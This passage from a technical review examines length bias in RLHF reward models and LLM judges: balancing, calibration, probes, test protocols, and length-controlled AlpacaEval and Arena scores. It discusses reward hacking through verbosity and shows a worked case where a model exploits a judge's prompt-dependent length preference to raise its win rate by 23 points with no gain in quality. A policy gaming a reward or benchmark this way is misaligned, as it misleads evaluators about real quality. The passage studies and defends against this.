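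In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons and trained a reward model based on Vicuna-7B on them. Balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to −0.11 and reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1%. The policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 125 tokens per answer, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 with the uncorrected reward model. GPT-4o judged the balanced policy's answers better in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's better in 45%, although GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers.

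A drop from 198 tokens to 125 is what one would expect if balancing had taught the reward model to dislike length. Singhal and colleagues saw a similar drop on Stack, but their RLCD results do not fit this explanation, because balancing left the correlation between the reward model's scores and length almost unchanged. The linear formula predicts a correlation of about zero on the balanced training pairs, so either the reward model behaved differently on the policy's own responses or it had learned something that a linear model cannot represent.

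### Reward models that penalize verbosity

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models penalize a correct answer for extra words. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, because a solution can be made longer or shorter and still be correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times. From each problem's attempts, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then wrote a more verbose version of each correct answer, and these versions averaged 477 words.

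The researchers counted how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, first using the concise version of the correct answer and then the verbose version. If length made no difference, the two rates would be the same.

All five reward models differed significantly in accuracy depending on whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. The oldest, a DeBERTa-based model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

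A small penalty for verbosity might be reasonable, since few readers want 477 words on a school maths problem, but ranking a wrong answer above a right one is much harder to justify. Fein and colleagues therefore ask that verbosity alone not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect response to a correct one, rather than that the model be neutral about length in general. The test is imperfect because the rewriting model may have added confusion or mistakes along with the extra words, and part of the penalty could be a response to those.

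The newer models' penalty has the same sign as the −0.238 in the worked example, but this doesn't show that leakage caused it. Curation could also have penalized verbosity directly, for example by favouring pairs with a concise winner. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the differences in quality and length in the models' training data.

Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, is another example of how much correlation with length can differ from dependence on it. Fein and colleagues count it among the models that overcorrect, yet its scores on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, have a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length. That figure pools many kinds of prompt and may be positive only because the benchmark's better answers are longer.

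### When length should count

A longer answer often contains more information, so a reward model that scores it higher may be responding to the content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models that act as judges, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split a response's win rate into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability is independent of length and covers trustworthiness, including correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. In controlled experiments, they found that length affected the judges' verdicts by changing the information mass.

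If reward models behave the same way, much of their apparent preference for length is a preference for information. A correction that removed every association with length would also remove the credit for giving the reader more information. But more information isn't always better. A judge may reward facts that are true but irrelevant, and how much detail a reader wants depends on the question.

Bu and colleagues base their method on that last point. They argue that a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short one. Their reward model produces a quality score and a length score, and a third component uses the prompt to set the weight of the length score. The reward model's accuracy on WebGPT was 63.2%, compared with 62.2% for the uncorrected model. The resulting policy averaged 228 tokens per answer.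 It won 37% of its comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%.

Of the four reward models compared, this one has the correlation with length closest to zero, at −0.02, and it is also the one designed to let length matter on some prompts. Mistakes in those prompt-specific preferences would not show up in the near-zero correlation, but if the preferences are right, forcing the reward to ignore length everywhere would make it worse.

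The evidence that they are right is incomplete. Bu and colleagues report results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but they sort the data by whether the longer or the shorter response won, so the groups can't show that the questions call for different lengths. They also examine four topic areas, including cooking and legal advice, where the correlation between human ratings and length varies. Their model's sensitivity to length follows that variation more closely than the other models' does. But long legal advice might get higher ratings because it covers more or because its length impresses readers, and the correlation would look the same in either case.

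The shape of the relationship between length and reward isn't conclusive either. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rises steeply with length for short responses, levels off for longer ones, and in some cases dips slightly for the longest. They then retrained the reward model with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and these predictions.

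Zero is probably not the right target for that correlation. We would expect this curve if length were a proxy for useful information, because a twenty-word answer often omits something important, while a five-hundred-word answer may have little left to add. A bias toward length that weakened as answers grew would produce the same curve. Penalizing the correlation removes some of the preference for useful information along with some of the bias.

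Zhao and colleagues also check whether a reward model is about equally accurate on pairs that the longer response won, which make up 58% of their test data, and on pairs that the shorter response won. They correctly note that a model could get every pair in the first group right using length alone. But unequal accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses length. In the example of 1,000 pairs, a reward model that always chose the better response would match the annotators' choices on 525 of the 600 pairs that the longer response won (88%), but on only 225 of the 400 that the shorter response won (56%). Closing that gap would mean penalizing good answers for being long. The same caution applies to the two groups in Bu and colleagues' results.

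### What a matched pair has to hold fixed

The stronger standard compares answers that differ only in length, but most edits that make an answer longer also change something else.

| Edit | What changes besides length | Appropriate effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Say the same things in more words | Reading time | None, or a small penalty |
| Add a missing step or a necessary warning | Information the reader needs | Increase |
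| Add true but irrelevant details | Information the reader doesn't need | None, or a penalty |
| Exceed a word limit set by the user | Compliance with the request | Decrease |
| Add hedges or bullet points | Another feature of style | Depends on that feature |

Only the first edit tests for a spurious dependence on length. The two answers must be equally correct, contain the same information, follow the user's instructions equally well and match in other features of style. They must also respond to the same prompt, because a detail that helps a beginner may be useless to an expert.

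Under this definition, a reward model can meet the stronger standard and still favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others, as long as the preference comes from what the answers contain. When a question calls for detail, adding relevant detail should raise the reward, but padding should not.

This leaves the problem of deciding whether two answers have the same substance. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the work on mean bias and leakage, one reader pointed out that developers can't directly observe whether an answer is good. They can only judge how good it looks, with more or less effort. The person who replied accepted this and said that training on pairs that match on a careful judgement can reduce a model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but can't take the model beyond that careful judgement.

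Tests for dependence have the same limit, because someone has to notice when an edit has changed the substance. For a maths problem, comparing the final answers with a known solution catches many of these changes. For an open-ended question, someone has to read both versions and check that they contain the same information.

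## Testing whether a length correction removed the dependence

A developer who has corrected a reward model for length can test the result by correlating reward with length among answers to the same prompt, measuring how the reward changes on matched pairs, measuring the trained policy's preferences on held-out ties, or checking how length changes when something optimizes the corrected reward. Each test can miss a dependence that another would detect.

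### Correlation among answers to one prompt

The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the policy that training will start from, scores them with the corrected reward model, and computes the correlation between reward and length within each prompt. This test takes the least work of the four because nobody has to edit or read any text.

Because that correlation is a signed average over prompts, opposite effects can cancel. Averaging absolute values instead creates a new problem. Chance alone gives 64 unrelated pairs of numbers a correlation of about 0.1 in one direction or the other, and eight pairs a correlation of about 0.3, so a reward model that ignored length completely would seem to depend on it. A better summary splits each prompt's responses at random into two halves, fits the slope of reward on length in each half, and averages the product of the two slopes:

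mean over prompts of s₁(x) · s₂(x).

Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out of the product, while a real slope adds its square whether it is positive or negative. In the 200-token example, the mean slope after the penalty was zero, but this product would average 0.0001.

Even the product measures only an association, so a perfect judge of quality will fail the test if better answers tend to be longer. The test also covers only the lengths the policy writes now, and training may change them.

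### Reward change on matched pairs

Matched pairs separate length from content, but writing thousands of them by hand is expensive. A quicker method is to have a language model rewrite each answer at a different length and compare the two rewards, although rewriting models also make changes they weren't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error and proposed a correction.

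Reber and colleagues tested an attribute that should make no difference to a reward model: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's gives −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite contains typos, so comparing their scores gives the correct effect of starting with a vowel, which is zero.

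Applied to length, the method compares these two scores:

- for an answer y that is long: r(x, long(short(y))) − r(x, short(y))
- for an answer y that is short: r(x, long(y)) − r(x, short(long(y)))

Here short(·) and long(·) are the texts the rewriting model produces when told to shorten or lengthen a text and change nothing else. The estimate is the average of these differences. The naive estimate is the average reward of reviews with the attribute minus the average reward of reviews without it. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the vowel reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

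The double-rewrite average is provably correct under two assumptions: the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else. Typo fixes meet the first assumption because GPT-4o makes them in both directions. The assumption is harder to meet for length, because a model tends to add examples and caveats when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. These changes don't cancel, so the estimate will include the value of the added material.

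Reber and colleagues tested the method on length, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. They altered the data so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of length's effect changed a great deal, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. But a sentiment classifier has little reason to respond to extra information, so this experiment can't show how the method performs on a reward model that does. Someone still has to read a sample of the pairs to check for added or missing facts. It is also useful to compare the originals' scores with those of their double rewrites. If the scores differ, the rewriting has changed something besides length.

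On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is plausible for comparisons that mix prompts, but not for the strong correlations that Singhal and colleagues found among answers to the same prompt. The company NCSOFT built one of the reward models to remove several biases, including length, from an earlier model, FsfairX. By the double-rewrite estimate, the new model improved less on length than it did by the naive estimate, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

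The average change on matched pairs is also signed, so increases and decreases can cancel, and the developer should report it for each kind of prompt. Separating answers that started short from those that started long also helps, because a reward that peaks at a middle length can favour lengthening the short ones and shortening the long ones. To get a squared measure, the developer can rewrite each answer twice, independently, and multiply the two estimated differences, as with the two halves above.

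### Squared margins on held-out ties

Passing both of these tests clears the reward model but not the policy, whose own preference shows up in its implicit reward. For a tie between responses A and B to prompt x, the margin is

m = β log(π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)),

and the measure is the mean of m² over a set of ties kept out of training. Moya and colleagues call it counterfactual energy. Because of the squaring, it doesn't matter which response comes first in the formula.

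Suppose each tie in the 200-token example pairs a 200-token answer with a version padded to 250 tokens, and the policy has reached the optimum. Before the penalty, the margin in favour of padding is 1 on open-ended questions and 0 on factual ones, so the mean margin and the mean squared margin are both 0.5. After the penalty, the margins are 0.5 and −0.5, so the mean is zero but the mean square is 0.25.

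The square root of that number, 0.5, is a typical margin in reward points. A margin of that size multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.65 when β is 1, but by about 148 when β is 0.1. Squared margins are therefore comparable only between policies trained with the same β, unless developers first divide the square roots by β.

Moya and colleagues show that, in the simplified model with a fixed list of features, counterfactual energy is proportional to the true spurious energy if the held-out ties vary in the same way as the training data. They use the gradient of counterfactual energy to choose which ties to train on. In two tasks with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, training on these ties gave higher accuracy than training on randomly chosen ones when the spurious correlation was reversed. This is indirect evidence that the measure tracks something real in language models.

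The measure's reliability depends on the quality of the ties. If the padded versions come from a different model than the originals, the trained policy may assign them low probability because of their style, and the margin will include that effect. Having one model rewrite both responses reduces the problem. Margins are also noisy for long texts, because small changes in probability accumulate over many tokens. If the held-out ties come from the same editing rule as ties used in training, a small value may show only that training has made the policy insensitive to that particular edit. Outsiders usually can't run this test, since it requires token probabilities from both the policy and its reference model.

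### Length after selection or further training

The remaining test applies optimization and measures what comes out. With best-of-N, the developer computes

mean over prompts of (length of the selected response − mean length of all N candidates)

for several values of N. With training, the developer compares the policy's mean length before and after, at two or more values of β. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a best-of-N run or a short training run for every proposed correction, with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same corrected reward can behave differently with each.

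This test uses only text that the policy writes, but the developer needs to measure the change in length for each kind of prompt, since the overall average can look right by accident. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers averaged 192 tokens before training. The average was 204 after training without a length penalty, 188 with the lighter of two per-token penalties, and 170 with the heavier. A penalty slightly below the lighter one would probably have brought the average back to 192, making it look as if training had not affected length.

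Length can also grow for a good reason, such as when thorough answers tend to be longer. If a program can check the answers, the developer can compare the length of each correct selected answer with the lengths of the other correct candidates for the same problem. This removes the part of the increase in length that comes from correctness.

### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that needs no retraining and no new annotations. It works on scores that a reward model has already produced:

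1. Collect many responses and record the length and reward of each.
2. For a given length, take the responses closest to it in length, up to a set fraction of the data. Fit a straight line of reward on length to those responses, giving the closest ones the most weight, and read off the predicted reward at that length.
3. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to responses whose rewards lie far from the prediction, so that outliers don't distort it.
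4. Do this across the whole range of lengths. The predictions form a smooth curve r̂(length).
5. Subtract the curve from the reward: r_cal(x, y) = r(x, y) − r̂(length of y).

Statisticians call steps 2 to 4 robust locally weighted regression. The curve adapts to each reward model's scale and can be steep for short answers and flat for long ones, unlike a fixed penalty per token. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

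The method assumes that the reward is the sum of a true quality score and a bias that depends only on length and changes slowly with it, and that length is unrelated to quality, so responses of every length are equally good on average. When the second assumption is false, part of the curve reflects real differences in quality, and subtracting the whole curve overcorrects, much as balancing the data does. Huang and colleagues provide a constant that scales the curve up or down for such cases.

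r̂ does not depend on the prompt. Padding an answer from 200 tokens to 250 therefore changes the calibrated reward by the change in the original reward minus a fixed amount, r̂(250) − r̂(200), that is the same on every prompt. Calibration allows the penalty to be nonlinear in length, but like the uniform penalty in the 200-token example, it leaves the differences between prompts in place.

In the original experiments, Huang and colleagues used the method to calibrate 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a fixed length penalty, and the worst loss was about one point. The mean absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

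For eight reward models with a strong length bias, they also measured how much a language model's win rate changed when it was asked to be concise or verbose. Their index of this sensitivity fell from 21–38% to 9–12% after the length correction. Asking for a longer answer changes the content as well as the length, but this measure is still closer to a test of dependence than a correlation is.

The calibrated rewards were also better for training. For each of about 60,000 instructions, Huang and colleagues took five responses, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and ran DPO on the pairs. They evaluated the policies by their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which has 805 mostly open-ended instructions and uses a language model to judge the answers.

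| Starting model and reward model | Length-adjusted win rate: original reward → fixed penalty → calibration | Mean characters: before DPO → original reward → calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% → 50.0% → 51.4% | 1,967 → 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% → 48.4% → 50.5% | 1,967 → 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% → 67.5% → 69.5% | 1,521 → 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% → 66.3% → 70.5% | 1,521 → 2,106 → 1,780 |

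Calibration beat the original reward by 7 to 10 points and the fixed penalty by 1 to 4. It also reduced how much DPO lowered the models' average score on eight other benchmarks. These gains are in the setting that matters, since the training pairs came from responses to the same prompt. The calibrated Llama policies wrote responses about 100 characters shorter than before DPO, and the calibrated Gemma policies wrote responses about 270 characters longer. Either change could come from a remaining dependence on length or from better answers that happened to be shorter or longer.

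### Re-testing the calibration within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues tested the same calibration on the five reward models from the verbosity test on GSM8K: three recent Skywork models built on different base models, a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older DeBERTa-based model. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 candidate answers to each prompt, and they selected the one the reward model scored highest. They fitted the calibration on one set of prompts and evaluated it on separate prompts, 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

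They compared the calibration with Fein and colleagues' linear probe. The probe removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short responses to the same prompt.

By the pooled measure, calibration succeeded. Averaged over the five reward models, the absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the results were different:

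| AlpacaEval | DeBERTa | Allen | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | +0.168 | −0.061 | +0.134 | +0.065 | +0.088 |
| Within-prompt correlation, calibrated | +0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| Within-prompt correlation, probe | +0.005 | −0.011 | +0.087 | +0.032 | +0.041 |
| Win rate over uncorrected, calibrated | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
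| Win rate over uncorrected, probe | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

Calibration raised the mean absolute within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.116. All three Skywork models changed from favouring long answers to favouring short ones, and two of their correlations ended further from zero than they started. The Allen model already favoured short answers, and calibration made it favour them more. The probe moved all five correlations toward zero without changing any signs, and reduced their mean absolute value to 0.035.

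The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers each corrected reward model picked with those its uncorrected version picked. Calibration led to significantly worse answers for the Allen and Skywork-Qwen-8B models, significantly better ones for DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and no clear difference for Skywork-Llama-8B. The probe improved the answers for four of the five models.

| GSM8K | DeBERTa | Allen | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
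|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | +0.297 | +0.030 | +0.022 | −0.005 | −0.024 |
| Within-prompt correlation, calibrated | +0.015 | +0.146 | +0.112 | +0.134 | +0.074 |
| Within-prompt correlation, probe | −0.005 | +0.001 | −0.007 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Accuracy of selected answers, uncorrected | 32.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of selected answers, calibrated | 32.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 66.2% |
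| Accuracy of selected answers, probe | 36.4% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |

On GSM8K, the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096 with calibration and fell to 0.007 with the probe. Calibration nearly eliminated the strong correlation in DeBERTa, the older reward model, but raised the average for the four newer models from 0.020 to 0.117. Mean accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with calibration, mostly because the Allen model dropped 3.6 points, and rose to 62.8% with the probe, mostly because DeBERTa improved.

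So calibration helped the reward model with the strong bias, which agrees with the original results, but it made the newer ones depend on length when they mostly hadn't before. A correlation between reward and length couldn't establish this alone, since it might reflect quality. But calibration only subtracts a function of length from the reward, so any change it makes in how the reward varies among answers to one prompt comes from length alone.

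### Why selection and training follow the within-prompt figure

The pooled covariance between reward and length is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' average rewards and average lengths.

The between-prompt part doesn't affect best-of-N or the optimal policy, because both depend only on the relative scores of answers to the same prompt. But calibration brings the sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt parts to about zero, so if the between-prompt part isn't zero, the within-prompt part must be about equal in size and opposite in sign.

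Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that both score 1. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.4 for every 100 tokens. Subtracting that line reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, but it also makes the longer answer to each question score 0.4 less than the shorter one.

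This may explain why the signs differ between the two sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, requests that call for long answers may tend to receive high scores, in which case calibration would leave a penalty on length within each prompt. On GSM8K, harder problems need longer solutions and probably receive lower scores, so calibration would leave a bonus for length. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the direction of nearly all the calibrated correlations. It also suggests why the probe did better, since its direction comes from long and short answers to the same prompt.

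The within-prompt correlation also roughly predicts how much selection will change length. If reward and length are jointly Gaussian among a prompt's answers, with correlation ρ, picking the highest-reward answer of 64 shifts the expected length by about 2.3ρ standard deviations, because the highest of 64 Gaussian draws is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on AlpacaEval, selecting by the uncorrected reward would give answers about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average, and selecting by the calibrated reward would give answers about 0.5 standard deviations shorter than average.

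For a trained policy, the corresponding formula is

change in mean length on prompt x ≈ Cov_x(r, length)/β,

where Cov_x is the covariance among the reference policy's answers to x. It is exact in the Gaussian example with straight-line rewards and a good approximation elsewhere when β is large. Here too, the covariance between prompts doesn't appear.

### How much weight the re-test can bear

The effects on answer quality were small. Calibration's win rates ranged from 1.8 points below 50% to 1.2 points above, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the length-adjusted win rate can shift when answer lengths change. The within-prompt correlations are small compared with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. All the answers came from a single 1-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model's answers might vary in length for different reasons. Selecting the best of 64 answers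 only roughly approximates training a policy.

The researchers set the calibration constant to 1, which brings the pooled correlation to about zero, and did not tune it. Huang and colleagues had also used one setting for all reward models. A weaker correction would have done less harm on some reward models. For Skywork-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.134 to −0.065, so about two-thirds of the correction might have brought it to zero. But on GSM8K the same reward model's correlation rose from +0.022 to +0.112, so even a weak correction would have moved it further from zero, and no single positive constant would have worked for both datasets.

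An independent replication of the probe's results would be valuable because Lamparth and Fein worked on both the probe and the re-test. On the Allen model, the probe reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from −0.061 to −0.011, but its win rate of 46.2% was the worst in the experiment, possibly because the removed direction also carried information about quality. The correlations are signed averages over prompts, so positive and negative effects may cancel out. Neither correction has therefore been shown to meet the stronger standard, and calibration clearly failed it on the newer reward models.

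### A minimal test protocol

The four tests fit into a procedure that a developer can run for any length correction:

1. **Set the terms in advance.** List the kinds of prompt that matter and the range of lengths to cover. Choose a tolerance from the planned strength of optimization. To keep padding from changing the odds by more than a factor of two at the optimum, the reward change must stay below 0.69β, which is 0.028 when β is 0.04. Keep the prompts for testing separate from those used to fit the correction.
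2. **Check within prompts.** For a few hundred prompts, score 64 answers each with the original and corrected rewards. Report the mean correlation for each kind of prompt and the averaged product of slopes from the two halves. Also report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after, because a correction that merely shrinks every score will shrink the slopes too.
3. **Check matched pairs.** Rewrite a few hundred answers twice, starting from both short and long ones, and have someone read a sample for changes in content. Report the mean and mean squared reward change for each kind of prompt.
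4. **Optimize.** Run best-of-N at several values of N, or short training runs at two values of β, with two different reference policies. Report length for each kind of prompt, along with accuracy on problems that have checkable answers.
5. **Check the policy.** After training, compute the mean squared margin on held-out ties, for policies trained with and without the correction.

It makes sense to run the within-prompt check first, because it takes little effort and would have exposed the problem with calibration. A large correlation in that check is a reason to look at matched pairs before rejecting the correction. The correction fails the stronger standard if the reward changes by more than the tolerance on any important kind of matched pair and a reader confirms that the paired responses have the same content.

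## Length and style corrections in evaluation scores

The win rates in the re-test of calibration were adjusted for length because the language models that judge answers often favour long ones, as reward models do. The usual adjustment estimates how much length helps on average and removes that amount from each model's final score, without changing the judge.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces such an adjustment for AlpacaEval. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and outputs the probability that the evaluated answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

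The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression on the judge's outputs:

P(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The first term is the overall difference in strength between the two models. In the second, Δ is the evaluated answer's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ_m is the fitted effect of length. The tanh function flattens, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96. In the third term, γ_x is the prompt's difficulty, estimated from a joint fit over all models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

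Setting Δ to zero removes the length term, and averaging over prompts gives the corrected score:

corrected win rate = 100 × mean over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. An ideal correction would leave the corrected scores in each row below nearly equal, except for differences due to the answers' content.

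| Win rate: raw → corrected | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to each model's win rate, fell from 25% to 10%, but the improvement was uneven. Mixtral's score became almost the same across the prompts, while the gap between Claude 2.1's scores for concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's gap widened slightly.

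The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). It also can't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because the Arena ranking reflected whatever preference for length the voters had. It more likely means that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than the voters did and that the correction removed much of the excess.

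### Arena's style control

Arena's voters turned out to have a preference for length as well. In 2024, the group that ran the site published LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which added four style features to the Bradley–Terry fit behind the leaderboard: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The new fit is

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + w · z ),

where β is a model's strength, z lists the style differences between the two answers and w holds one coefficient for each feature. Each difference is (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B), which is then normalized. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

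| Fitted coefficient | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalization puts each feature in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient on lists falls by almost three-quarters when the fit also includes length, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

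| Overall rank | Original | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These shifts are large and depend on which features are controlled for. Claude 3 Opus ranks higher with the formatting controls alone than with all four controls.

The site, now called Arena, still uses this approach, and its *FAQ* gives style control as the reason its Bradley–Terry fit takes additional features. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested emoji counts and five categories of tone as further features. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and almost zero for emoji. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more terms from May 2026, for votes collected when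 a direct chat turns into a comparison. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat. The changelog lists no changes to the style features between May and late October.

The left-hand bias is easier to measure than length bias. If Arena assigns models to sides at random, being on the left is unrelated to quality, so the fitted coefficient measures only the bias. Length can be related to quality, so its coefficient may also reflect differences in quality.

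### Correcting a score and correcting a judge

Neither regression changes any votes. Given an answer and a padded version with the same content, the judge would still prefer whichever one it preferred before. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) states explicitly that the length control in another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2, recombines the same pairwise judgements without changing the responses or the judge's decisions. Other descriptions are looser. For example, *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) says the length-controlled win rate "removes the length bias".

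A score corrected for length can still reward length, and correcting the score requires much less than correcting the judge. To correct the judge, evaluators would have to change how it responds to matched pairs of answers, so that padding no longer changed its verdict on any important kind of prompt.

Suppose a benchmark has two equally difficult prompts, one open-ended and one factual, each representing half of its instructions. The evaluated model and the baseline are equally good. The judge adds one point to the log-odds that the longer answer wins on the open-ended prompt and subtracts one point on the factual prompt. At first, the evaluated model's answer to each prompt is longer than the baseline's half the time and shorter by the same amount the other half. Its developer then trains it to write the longer answer to the open-ended prompt and the shorter answer to the factual one.

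| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, open-ended prompt | 73% when longer, 27% when shorter | 73% (always longer) |
| Win rate, factual prompt | 27% when longer, 73% when shorter | 73% (always shorter) |
| Mean length difference from baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted length coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Raw win rate | 50% | 73% |
| Corrected win rate | 50% | 73% |

The opposite effects cancel in the coefficient, so the regression shows no effect of length, and the whole 23-point gain looks like a gain in quality. The answers are no better than before, and their average length hasn't changed.

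A separate length coefficient for each prompt would reveal the two effects in the first column. It would not help in the second, where the model's answers to each prompt no longer vary in length, so the fit cannot separate length from quality. Arena has an advantage here because it estimates its style coefficients from many models at once. It also publishes rankings for categories such as hard prompts, but these help only if voters' preference for length is fairly uniform within a category.

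Dubois and colleagues suggest trying their correction in RLHF. The natural way would be to subtract the fitted length term from the judge's log-odds for each training pair. For a given difference in length, this would change the training signal by the same amount on every prompt, so it would share the weakness of the uniform penalty in the 200-token example.

### When length carries information

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator between the model and the judge's vote. In their account, the evaluated model writes longer answers, and the judge rewards them for their length. As with reward models, though, the judge may instead be rewarding the extra information in those answers.

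A length correction can remove credit for useful content even when the judge ignores length. In a hypothetical evaluation, the model matches the baseline on half of the prompts. On the other half, it adds a warning that makes the answer longer and, because the information is valuable, raises its log-odds of winning by one. The model wins 50% of the first group and 73% of the second, for a raw win rate of 62%. Since the longer answers win more often, the regression can attribute the whole difference to length. Setting the length difference to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

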